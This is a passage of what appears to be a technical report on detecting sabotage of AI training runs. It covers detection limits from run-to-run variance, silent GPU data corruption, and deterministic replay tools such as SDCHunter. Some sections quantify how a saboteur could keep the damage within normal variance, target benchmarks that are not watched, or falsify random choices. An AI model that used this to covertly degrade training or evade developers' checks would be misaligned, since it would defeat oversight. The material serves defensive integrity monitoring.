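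Averages can also hide an occasional very bad run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was very consistent in 48 of the 50 runs. The other two, both at the largest size, had loss spikes and sudden drops in performance, although nobody had interfered with them. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), results for 111-million-parameter models varied very little between five seeds except at the highest learning rate, where the loss sometimes spiked and some runs did not fully recover.

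Results can vary far more in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They tried several datasets and training schedules, then repeated one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider gap than any improvement they had been trying to explain. The weak run did much worse on logic and failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. An engineer who saw only the weak run would have good reason to look for a bug or sabotage.

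### What a comparison can detect

Suppose a developer suspects a change to the training code and can train n models with it and n without it. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference the change makes. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

The developer decides to raise an alarm if the averages differ by more than 1.96 of these standard deviations in either direction. Chance alone will do that 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching a real difference, that difference has to exceed the threshold by a further 0.84 standard deviations:

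δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n)

n = 2 · (2.80)² · (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/δ)²

If the sabotage lowers performance by one standard deviation, the developer needs 16 runs in each group. For half a standard deviation the number is 63, and for a tenth it is about 1,570. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the same calculation with a 90% chance of detection. They would have needed about 11 runs per configuration to confirm their largest effect and about 40 to confirm one half that size, but they lacked the resources for either.

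More often there is just one suspect run to compare with n clean reference runs. The gap between its score and the reference average has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/n), because both the suspect run and the average are subject to chance. The developer cares only about a worse result, so the 5% threshold is 1.645 standard deviations on one side:

δ = (1.645 + 0.84) · σ√(1 + 1/n) ≈ 2.49 · σ√(1 + 1/n)

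Additional reference runs soon stop helping because the suspect run is still a single random draw. Even with infinitely many reference runs, the sabotage has to lower performance by about two and a half standard deviations before the developer has an 80% chance of noticing it.

This assumes that the developer knows σ. Usually the developer has to estimate it from the same few reference runs, and an estimate from three runs can easily be off by half. With three reference runs, treating the estimate as exact would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12%. To keep the rate at 5%, the threshold has to rise from 1.645 to 2.92 estimated standard deviations. The table gives the drop, in units of the true σ, that the developer then has an 80% chance of detecting.

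| Clean reference runs | σ known in advance | σ estimated from the reference runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 σ | 4.6 σ |
| 5 | 2.7 σ | 3.3 σ |
| 10 | 2.6 σ | 2.8 σ |
| 20 | 2.5 σ | 2.6 σ |

Suppose again that a model's clean runs average 70 points with a standard deviation of 1 point (the numbers are invented). The developer has five clean runs and knows the standard deviation. An alarm goes off if the suspect run scores more than 1.8 points below the average of those five, or below roughly 68.2. Sabotage that lowers the score by one point will set off the alarm only 23% of the time. The loss must be 2.7 points for the alarm to go off 80% of the time, or 3.3 points if the developer has to estimate the standard deviation from the five runs. Confirming a one-point loss by comparing two groups of runs would take 32 complete training runs, and confirming a half-point loss would take 126.

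The same calculation can be applied to the ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained. Suppose a developer estimated σ from those ten and compared an eleventh model with them.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation | Drop with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
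| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 5.0 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 5.8 |

The comparison would detect quite subtle damage on HellaSwag, but in maths and programming a model could lose more than a third of its score before the developer had a good chance of noticing. These models were weak at both subjects. A stronger model would have different figures, but a large test would still be important.

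Madaan and colleagues also found that probabilities are less noisy than right-or-wrong scores. On ARC-Challenge, the average score was 46 times its standard deviation when they counted correct answers and 382 times when they used the probability the model gave its chosen answer. The difference probably overstates the benefit, since damage that lowers accuracy by several points may shift the probabilities only slightly. Still, recording probabilities requires nothing extra, so developers should keep them.

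Running many benchmarks makes it more likely that one of them covers whatever the saboteur damaged, but each benchmark also adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, 64% of clean runs will fail at least one. Bringing the overall false-alarm rate back to 5% requires a stricter threshold for each test, which raises the smallest detectable loss on any one benchmark from about 2.5 to 3.6 standard deviations, even with unlimited reference runs.

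These formulas also assume a normal distribution, which the language-model studies give reason to doubt. In *PolyPythias*, two of the ten largest models were outliers even though nobody had sabotaged them. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of sabotage than the nominal 5% suggests, especially if the training recipe is prone to loss spikes.

### When there is only one run

Frontier developers prefer to use their computing power to train a better model rather than train the same one twice. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats repeating training with different random seeds as requiring too much compute for large language models, and *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) relies on single runs even at 1.6 billion parameters.

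Having no second run to compare against is a more serious obstacle to detecting sabotage than the variation between runs. The NVIDIA runs agreed so closely that, with three of them as a reference, a fourth would have a good chance of standing out if its loss were just 0.2% too high. Variation between those runs would therefore do little to hide sabotage. A developer with only one run needs a substitute for the reference runs.

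One way to estimate the spread with less compute is to repeat only the end of a run. *Metadata Conditioning* ran the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, on different data, and the average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. All three models shared the first nine tenths of training, so the comparison could not reveal early sabotage and probably understates the spread between complete runs.

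*Signal and Noise* proposes measuring how much the score fluctuates across the last few checkpoints of a single run. This gives an estimate of σ with almost no extra compute. However, it doesn't establish what the average score should be, and damage present from the first step lowers all those checkpoints together.

To estimate the average itself, developers use scaling laws. They train a series of smaller models, fit a formula to the losses and extrapolate to the full size. A common form is:

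L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit, including E, the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. If the full run's final loss is well above the predicted loss, something may be wrong.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that in Pythia, a family of open language models, predictions remained reliable for a model 34 times larger than those used in the fit. A single model could still make the predictions worse, as including the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model sometimes did. The guide recommends spending a limited budget on more model sizes, each with its own seed, rather than on repeats of one size. This is sensible for prediction but gives the developer a poorer estimate of σ.

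A prediction has its own error, σₚ, which takes the place of the uncertainty in the reference average:

δ ≈ 2.49 · √(σ² + σₚ²)

Suppose the full-size loss is near 2 with a σ of 0.001, and the prediction is typically wrong by 1%, or 0.02. The smallest detectable shortfall is then about 0.05. Almost all of that comes from the prediction error, so it would still be about 0.05 if the full run were perfectly repeatable. Comparing the run with a real clean repeat with the same σ, instead of a prediction, would reduce it to less than 0.004.

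Scaling laws can also miss sabotage because the smaller models usually share their code and data with the full run. If a saboteur has changed that shared code, the small models will be worse too, and the fitted curve will predict the damaged result. The method can reveal only damage that grows with scale or begins after the small runs. Even then, engineers would have to rule out other causes for a large model falling short of the prediction, such as settings that work only at small sizes.

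Developers also monitor the run as it happens by recording the loss, and usually the gradient norm (the square root of the sum of the squared gradient components), at every step. A sudden jump in the norm means the next update could be unusually large, and the jump may come before a loss spike.

Comparing a run's recent loss with its earlier loss works well for detecting abrupt damage. Suppose the loss varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average over 1,000 steps varies far less, so engineers could compare it with the average over the previous 1,000 steps and notice a lasting jump of about 0.002, after allowing for the normal downward trend. A legitimate change in the learning rate or the data mix can cause a jump of the same size, so they also need a record of what changed and when. Damage that builds up slowly causes no jump, so this comparison misses it.

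Automatic rules for stopping a run tend to be much cruder. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) counts a run as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. Under this rule, two of four runs diverged, though all four differed only in their seed. Noisy data made divergence more likely, and larger models were more sensitive to the noise. Since the same bad data can make one run diverge and not another, a repeat that trains normally doesn't show that the data is good.

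With clean data, none of 20 seeds diverged at any size in that study, but 20 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. One diverged run is a reason to inspect the data, but only weak evidence that somebody tampered with it.

In the two bad runs in *PolyPythias*, statistics of the weights began to look abnormal long before the test scores fell. A model using those statistics could explain the poor final results very well once training was over, but it could predict them reliably only with data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. By then, a developer would already have spent most of the training budget.

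### Why a saboteur is harder to catch than bad luck

Chance makes some training runs slightly worse and others bad enough to attract attention. A saboteur can choose the size of the effect and keep it within the normal spread between runs.

Averaging over many runs reduces random variation but not the effect of sabotage that pushes every run in the same direction. If sabotage lowers every run's score by half a standard deviation, averaging about 25 runs gives an 80% chance of detecting it, provided the developer knows the average score without sabotage exactly. In practice, developers keep changing the model, data and code, so there is no fixed average to compare with. A saboteur can also stop, or interfere with only a few important runs.

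Random variation also isn't aimed at avoiding the developer's tests, whereas an insider may know exactly which benchmarks managers look at and do the damage elsewhere. Equal scores don't rule this out, because models with the same score can still behave differently. In *PolyPythias*, models trained from different seeds without any interference reached similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers.

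Developers can compare more than the score. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues trained 100 small classifiers to tell two kinds of image apart. They recorded how strongly each classifier favoured one answer over the other on every test image. They compared each model's distribution of these values with the distribution for the average of the other 99 models.

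The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two distributions match, measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. With thousands of test images, it flags even trivial differences. Banerjee and colleagues therefore measured what share of the images they had to trim before the two distributions became compatible. A model that needs a lot of trimming is unusual. Two of their models had about the same accuracy, but one was uncertain far more often. The method needs a large group of clean models, so it suits small experiments better than a single frontier run.

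An attacker can falsify the random choices made during training, although the seed and everything that follows from it are usually treated as neutral and any harm they cause as bad luck. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) showed that falsifying these choices can harm an image classifier while its overall accuracy stays within normal run-to-run variation. They point out that the attacker can then blame chance, and that an outside auditor would find it hard to prove otherwise. Their experiments used small image models, so they show that such interference is possible but not how well it would work on a large language model. An auditor cannot tell from overall accuracy whether the random choices were falsified, and would need a record of those choices to check them.

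The software beneath the training code is also vulnerable. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty et al., 2026) showed that a compromised runtime library can interfere with training without common malware scanners flagging it.

Reference runs still limit how much damage a saboteur can do. In the example with five clean runs and a standard deviation of 1 point, an honest run has a 5% chance of being flagged. A saboteur who will accept at most a 10% chance can lower performance by only about 0.4 points. If the developer has neither reference runs nor a trustworthy prediction, there is no such test, and the saboteur can lower performance by as much as managers will dismiss as a disappointing run.

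## Hardware faults and bugs that look like interference

Like sabotage, and unlike bad luck, a faulty chip or a bug in the code is a definite cause that engineers can in principle find and remove. Such faults are likely when training a large model for months, and some produce no error message.

### How a faulty GPU passes its tests

Most hardware failures are obvious because the machine will not start or the job crashes. In silent data corruption (SDC), the chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, and the program keeps using it. In a 2025 engineering post, Meta puts the SDC rate at about one fault per thousand devices. The rate for random bit flips, such as those from cosmic rays, had been one per million.

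Error-correcting code (ECC) protects GPU memory by storing a few extra bits with each piece of data, which lets the hardware detect and usually repair a flipped bit. But ECC doesn't check the arithmetic that produces the data, so if a worn circuit multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 46, the memory will store 46 correctly. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found no link between ECC error counts and silent corruption. The chips' temperatures, clock speeds and status registers also looked normal.

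Owners of large clusters weed out bad chips with stress tests, typically long loops of matrix multiplication. At ByteDance, these synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Standard hardware diagnostics caught 30%, and GPU-Burn, a widely used stress test, caught 20%. Even a method that searches for inputs likely to expose a fault caught only 37.5%.

A defect may affect only one kind of calculation. Of the 23 GPUs, four first failed in ordinary matrix multiplication, four in a kernel for mixture-of-experts models and three in attention. The other twelve first failed in six other kinds of kernel, two in each. A defect may also affect only some number formats. Four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication gave wrong answers in single precision, double precision or both, but correct ones in bfloat16, so a test that used only bfloat16 would have missed the fault in all four.

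Whether a defective GPU gives a wrong answer can also depend on the input values. Zheng and colleagues repeated one single-precision multiplication on three defective GPUs with inputs of different sizes. Two gave wrong answers at every size, but the third did so only within certain ranges, and its errors were smaller than 0.001. No test can try every combination of values, so a GPU can get millions of multiplications right in testing and still fail on one that a particular model needs.

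A faulty chip may make an error only occasionally, even when it runs a calculation on values that can trigger the fault. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed the faults, the share of replays with an error ranged from 100% down to 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, a separate ByteDance study, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 50 times on a faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run differed. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but in rare cases the GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

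The vendor's diagnostics caught only two of eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues tested, although an earlier estimate had put the detection rate at about 70%. They attribute the gap to the strict stress tests that all eight machines had passed before entering the training cluster, which had already screened out machines with easier-to-detect faults.

Testing each GPU once, before use, would not be enough either, because a GPU that has worked correctly so far can start corrupting a run partway through. Only a quarter of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' study appeared before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation wears the circuits, gradually changing their electrical resistance until they make arithmetic errors.

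Sometimes the symptoms disappear during the investigation. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault. It then passed every offline test, but the fault came back a month later. Zheng and colleagues found that heavy monitoring lowered the error rate on two faulty GPUs, probably because it changed the timing of the computation. An engineer unaware of these effects might well suspect that somebody had stopped interfering once the investigation began.

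### How often it happens

Lei and colleagues looked for SDC during ordinary production training with AEGIS, a detection system that cross-checks selected calculations while the job runs. Over 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible training failure, such as a loss of NaN ("not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as 0/0). The overall rate is:

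35,000,000 / 18 ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so at this rate it would have an incident about every eight days but a visible failure only about every 49 days. A developer who relied on visible failures to detect incidents would miss five out of six.

The rate fell over time, from thirteen incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of bad GPUs. This is plausible, though a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten. At the later rate, 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 15 days. Both rates are probably too low, because AEGIS checked some calculations only occasionally to save time and did not cover every part of the model. Other checks found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed.

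Earlier reports from other developers give similar intervals. Google expected SDC to affect the training of Gemini Ultra, its largest model in 2023, "every week or two", according to the trade publication DCD. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed six of them to SDC, as Ma, Pei and colleagues note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). That is one every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

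Meta counted only interruptions, while most of ByteDance's incidents interrupted nothing, so Meta's reported rate is lower. Meta's rate of visible failures was more than three times ByteDance's. Different hardware, stricter screening at ByteDance, or different ways of attributing failures to a cause could each explain that gap.

A more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs had many more interruptions of this kind. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the unexpected total, to SDC and other numerical problems. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. Each machine caused about five interruptions on average, so one defect can look like a series of separate problems.

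Every incident AEGIS detected was reproducible on the same GPU, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. This points to defective chips rather than cosmic rays, which strike healthy chips at random. Google's Gemini report at first named cosmic rays as a cause of machine failures, but DCD noticed that Google later removed the mention without explanation.

AEGIS also raised 21 weaker alerts when a GPU's figures differed sharply from those of its peers. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common. Six more came from a single GPU over a month. Offline tools could not reproduce the problem, so ByteDance had a machine that it distrusted but could not prove faulty. These rates leave out such unresolved cases, which matters if an investigator uses them as prior odds of an accident.

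### Ten runs from one checkpoint

Zheng and colleagues describe how ByteDance engineers worked out the cause of one loss spike. The engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. Runs 1 and 2 both spiked sharply, which suggested a bug or a bad batch of data, since either would normally cause trouble on every repeat. But runs 3 and 4 went smoothly, so the engineers suspected silent data corruption (SDC). Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 also spiked, at different steps from the earlier failures.

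A mistake in the code would typically cause a failure at the same point each time. Very large gradients at random steps suggested faulty arithmetic circuits instead. The engineers stopped training, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

The first few runs show how easily a small number of repeats can mislead. Six of the ten runs spiked, and if each run had a 60% chance of a spike, two repeats would both spike 36% of the time and both run cleanly 16% of the time. An engineer who stopped after two repeats would probably have looked for a nonexistent bug if both had spiked, and might have attributed the original spike to chance if both had run cleanly.

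It was reasonable to suspect hardware because the spikes moved between runs, but this was not proof. When training is nondeterministic, an unstable model can also spike at different steps in different runs, and some bugs depend on timing. Someone who interfered occasionally could produce the same record. The ten runs mainly gave the engineers a reason to test the GPU itself, and that test settled the question.

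This approach takes much more computing power when errors are rare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a faulty GPU by repeated runs takes 2.9% of the computing power of the full training run if the GPU visibly disturbs the loss in 1% of steps, and 2.9 times that of the full run if it does so in 0.01% of steps.

### How the loss hides corruption

The ten-run case at least had a spike to investigate. Zheng and colleagues also tested widespread but mild corruption by altering a random 10% of tensor values during training (a tensor is a block of numbers, such as a matrix of weights). They changed the values by 1% in one run and by 10% in another. At first the loss differed from an unmodified run's by less than 0.1, or under 5%, and the difference became harder to see over 6,000 steps.

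A shift of a few percent is easy to overlook on a fluctuating curve with no reference run. Even a 1% shift would be obvious next to clean repeats as close as NVIDIA's, which differed by at most 0.06%.

Zheng and colleagues also injected faults into training to compare detection methods. Monitoring the loss caught 16% of them, on average 127 steps after the fault. Monitoring the gradient norm caught 17%, on average after 109 steps. By then the corrupted values had influenced more than a hundred updates, and any checkpoint saved in the meantime would include the damage.

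Simulated faults may not behave like real ones, so Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had kept out of production because they showed silent data corruption (SDC). They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The software was deterministic, and all the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the hardware. Some faults made individual values wrong by a factor of more than 100. But few values were wrong at once, and the error in the overall gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size on any machine.

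During pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. One machine's weights showed no drift for 450 steps, then quickly began to diverge. Most machines drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a hardware error mainly sets off the drift, while the shape of the loss surface determines how fast it grows. This matches the experiments in which changing a single bit of one starting weight led to a different model.

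Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the faulty machines to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the model trained on the healthy machine, and their answers differed from that model's no more than those of a model trained with a different random seed did. On one machine, however, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Spikes on other machines came earlier, so training had time to recover.

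Hardware errors can also waste work without stopping the job. Developers usually clip the gradient, which means scaling it down whenever its norm ‖g‖ exceeds a limit τ:

g ← g · τ / ‖g‖  if ‖g‖ > τ

Gradient clipping normally limits the damage from an extreme value by multiplying the gradient g by τ/‖g‖ whenever its norm exceeds a threshold τ. But if a corrupted value makes the norm infinite, this factor becomes zero, and so does the whole gradient. The optimizer still updates the weights, but only from its running averages of past gradients. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports this effect on a single GPU. In a job that averages gradients over thousands of GPUs, one faulty chip could discard the gradients from all of them for that step.

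### How much harm the faults do

Researchers disagree about how much silent data corruption damages a finished model. Ma and colleagues' pretraining results suggest that it usually does little damage. A post from Meta argues, without supporting measurements, that training can absorb only a limited subset of these faults, and that a run can seem to make progress for weeks or months while the model does not improve.

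The evidence from Ma and colleagues is also limited, because each of their runs used a single machine. They concede that longer training or larger models might have produced loss spikes in pretraining as well. Lei and colleagues show such a spike in a ByteDance job on around 10,000 GPUs, where SDC made both the loss and the gradient norm rise sharply.

In experiments with simulated faults, the harm depends heavily on how often faults occur. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of a 60-million-parameter model and measured its loss after 1,000 steps.

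| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In longer runs with a fault about every 100 steps, the loss after 10,000 steps was what a clean run had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Altenbernd and colleagues chose these fault rates as stress tests, and the rates are well above those developers have reported from real clusters. The results are therefore better evidence of how much harm corruption can do than of its usual effect.

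The damage a fault does also depends on where it occurs. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass rarely did lasting damage, whereas errors in the backward pass corrupted the gradient directly and could raise the final loss. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found the backward pass vulnerable, but they consider some forward-pass errors dangerous too. They trained two models of about 130 million parameters and corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of steps. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly attention links one token to another, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in several other places caused bigger initial jumps in the loss, but these faded.

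The teams disagree partly because they defined harm differently. Altenbernd and colleagues looked for losses outside the normal spread between seeds, which was about 0.006. Xia and colleagues compared their results with clean repeats, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005. A lasting difference of 0.002 would be more than four times the variation between Xia's repeats, but too small to stand out from Altenbernd's spread between seeds. A developer who cares only about model quality can ignore a change that small, but an investigator can't, because even a tiny difference may mean that a computation went wrong.

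The findings also support different detection methods. Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates. It may miss the query and key errors that most concern Xia and colleagues, because those errors cause so little disturbance when they occur.

### Mistaking hardware for software, and the reverse

Engineers who see a strange failure usually suspect the code first, which is reasonable because bugs are common and SDC is rare on any one device. But Zheng and colleagues write that engineers often spend days or weeks ruling out software explanations before they consider the hardware.

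The error message can also mislead. In one ByteDance job, a GPU made a silent error while recording which tokens should go to which part of a mixture-of-experts model. The program crashed a few lines later, when it tried to divide the tokens into groups and the sizes did not match. The message pointed to a correct line of code.

A hardware fault can also leave a pattern that looks deliberate. Lei and colleagues examined a table of 768 by 2,048 numbers produced by a faulty GPU. The errors came mostly in groups of four, at regular intervals across and down the table. The researchers traced the errors to a single processing unit on the chip, number 94, which failed only when it used its matrix circuits and solved the same problem correctly with its ordinary arithmetic circuits. A person might design errors this regular, but a broken circuit also produces them when it handles the same positions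 in every block of a calculation.

Software bugs can also look like hardware faults. During the AEGIS deployment, ByteDance's training framework read invalid input data, which caused a kernel to write outside its assigned memory. AEGIS compares some calculations from the forward pass with their repetition in the backward pass. The results no longer matched, so it raised the same alarm as it would for a defective GPU. Lei and colleagues identified the framework as the cause but do not report how long that took.

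A stray write of this kind overwrites whatever is next to the block in memory, which can vary from run to run. The same bug may corrupt an important number in one run and have no effect in the next, so it can come and go like a hardware fault. Unlike a hardware fault, it will also occur when the code is run on other machines.

AEGIS caught this bug only because the bug made two versions of the same calculation give different results. Many bugs cause no such difference. If the code divides by the wrong number at every step, for example, healthy GPUs will all produce the same wrong answer, and repeating the calculation with the same code will give that answer again.

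## Replaying training exactly to find where a computation went wrong

Repeating a calculation exactly can reveal most faults, but not mistakes in the code. In ordinary training, even healthy runs differ, so engineers have to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. In deterministic training, healthy machines that carry out the same computation must agree to the last bit, so a single differing bit is evidence of a fault, and engineers don't need a standard deviation or reference runs to interpret it.

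Zhou and colleagues compare this test with two weaker ones. The first compares loss curves or accuracy, which can match between two runs even when the values inside the network differ. The second compares tensors and ignores any difference below some tolerance. No single tolerance suits the whole model, because a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the raw output scores but indicate a serious bug in a normalisation constant. An exact comparison needs no tolerance. It also helps locate the fault, because everything computed before the fault matches and the first tensor that differs lies at or just after the faulty operation.

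### What has to stay fixed

Deterministic training still uses randomness to shuffle the data and switch off parts of the network. But as Zheng and colleagues define it, the program records or regenerates the same random sequences whenever it starts from the same checkpoint and settings.

Ordinary checkpoints may not save enough state to replay training exactly. In 2022, Xu and colleagues found that the basic checkpoint functions of two popular training frameworks saved the weights but not the state of the random number generators. Their tool, DETrain, identified what else a program needed. It saved the generator states, which added only about 10 kilobytes to a checkpoint in PyTorch but more than a gigabyte for a few models in TensorFlow. A shuffled dataset was too large to save, so DETrain recreated it by rerunning the training loop with only the shuffling. For each of 29 models, two complete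 runs and four replays from checkpoints ended with identical weights.

On a cluster, the random numbers and the data order must not depend on how engineers divide the work. *OPEN-1B* computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the number of threads doesn't affect the result. It also defines the training data as one fixed sequence of text windows. Changing the number of GPUs changes which machine reads each window, but not the windows or their order.

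The computation must also be deterministic. ByteDance's engineers fix the choice of kernels and the communication order, switch on every deterministic option in their software, and put atomic adds in a fixed order. They also rewrote some kernels whose output could still depend on timing.

ByteDance keeps these constraints on throughout production training. If engineers turned them on only after an incident, the replay would use different kernels and a different order of addition from the run that went wrong. A mismatch could then come from the change of settings, and a match between two replays would be little evidence about the original run.

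### The cost of determinism

Zheng and colleagues report that making training deterministic on ByteDance's system changes the time per step by less than 0.01%, which would add at most 13 minutes to a 90-day run. Determinism also cut debugging time to 30% of its former level, because replaying a few steps can show whether a problem comes from the data, the model, the software or the hardware.

Other work has reported much larger slowdowns. DETrain slowed training by about 15% on average in PyTorch and 46% in TensorFlow, and two image classifiers took about twice as long. Two other models ran about 5% faster, because the framework's default kernels are not always the fastest. Xu and colleagues tested DETrain on a single older GPU and included the time spent saving checkpoints, so their figures are a poor guide to the slowdown on a modern cluster.

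Deterministic mode still cuts the speed of attention's backward pass by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues reordered the work so that cores spend less time idle, which made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. If both maximum figures applied to the same case, the loss of speed would shrink to about 20%. The effect on a whole run is smaller. If attention's backward pass takes a tenth of each step, cutting its speed by 37.9% lengthens the step by about 6%.

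To replay a whole reinforcement learning run, engineers also need text generation to be deterministic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this added about 61.5% overhead in an early implementation and about 34% after the SGLang team improved it.

ByteDance's figure is probably so low because its engineers had already rewritten the troublesome kernels and because many standard kernels are deterministic. The company also measured the figure itself, on its own software. A developer who starts from off-the-shelf kernels should expect a higher overhead, at least at first, but even a few percent seems acceptable for being able to test a suspicion exactly.

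### Google's replays of suspicious steps

Google used deterministic replay before ByteDance published its system. *Gemini* (2023) reports that "fully deterministic infrastructure" helped engineers quickly find the root causes of problems, including hardware failures, while developing Gemini Ultra. Google combined replay with programs that tested idle machines for silent data corruption.

Finding a faulty machine could still take many hours, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Training stopped during the search, and engineers then had to redo many steps that might be corrupt. For Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums from each device. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed genuine hardware corruption.

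In a run of a million steps, these rates would mean 2,500 replays and 150 cases of corruption. Google does not break down the other 2,350. Unusual batches and ordinary instability presumably account for most of them. They would also include steps affected by a bug in the code or a doctored data file, because replaying those steps would produce the same checksums. The replays ruled out hardware faults in these steps, but did not show that the steps were correct.

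### SDCHunter: from a cluster to one GPU

Zheng and colleagues describe a replay system, SDCHunter, in much more detail. ByteDance uses it as the first hardware check when a job shows a loss spike or an unexplained crash. SDCHunter has to search thousands of GPUs, and copying out every tensor for comparison made training more than 1,600 times slower in a test with a 50-billion-parameter model. It therefore starts with a quick, coarse comparison, then closely inspects only the part of the cluster that fails.

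Suppose a job uses 1,024 GPUs to run 16 copies of the model, with 64 GPUs per copy. SDCHunter returns to the latest checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves of eight copies. Both halves then process the same batches the job used before. Within each copy, the model's layers are split across groups of GPUs called pipeline stages, which pass results from one to the next. SDCHunter fingerprints the tensors passed between stages. On healthy hardware, every fingerprint in one half must equal its counterpart in the other.

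Comparing two equal halves avoids a problem with smaller test jobs, which is that the change of scale alone can alter the loss. The comparison typically adds about 3% more time, and it added between 1.1% and 3.9% in tests on 128 and 512 GPUs. In production, this stage replayed fewer than 100 steps.

If one replica disagrees with the rest, SDCHunter removes that replica's machines and the job resumes from the latest verified checkpoint, usually within an hour of the fault being isolated. If there are only two replicas and they disagree, SDCHunter runs a third on spare healthy machines to determine which one is wrong.

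After the main job has moved on, SDCHunter replays the problematic step on the suspect group and on a healthy group, fingerprinting the tensors layer by layer. If every tensor matches through layer 11 and a tensor in layer 12 does not, the fault lies in the operation that produced that tensor. Later layers will usually differ too, but only because they received a wrong input. The training software tracks which GPU computed which piece of each tensor, so engineers can trace the first mismatch to a single device.

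Finer inspection locates a fault more precisely but takes much longer, as Zheng and colleagues measured:

| Where fingerprints are taken | Added time | Coverage of the computation | What engineers can locate | Length of a one-hour replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | 5.65% | The GPU | 1 h 3 min |
| After each layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and, in part, the kernel | 1 h 22 min |
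| After each kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, the kernel and the tensor | 7 h 50 min |

Low coverage matters less than it appears to from the table, because a wrong value usually reaches the next point where the system takes a fingerprint. SDCHunter caught 91% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues injected, on average three steps after they occurred. Monitoring the loss caught far fewer, and much later. Fine inspection takes longer and can suppress the fault that engineers are looking for. It also produced NaN values that had not appeared in the original run.

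Finally, engineers confirm the diagnosis offline. They run the vendor's diagnostic tools, and if the GPU passes, they replay the calculation that triggered the alert again and again. If a fault recurs in a fraction p of replays, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

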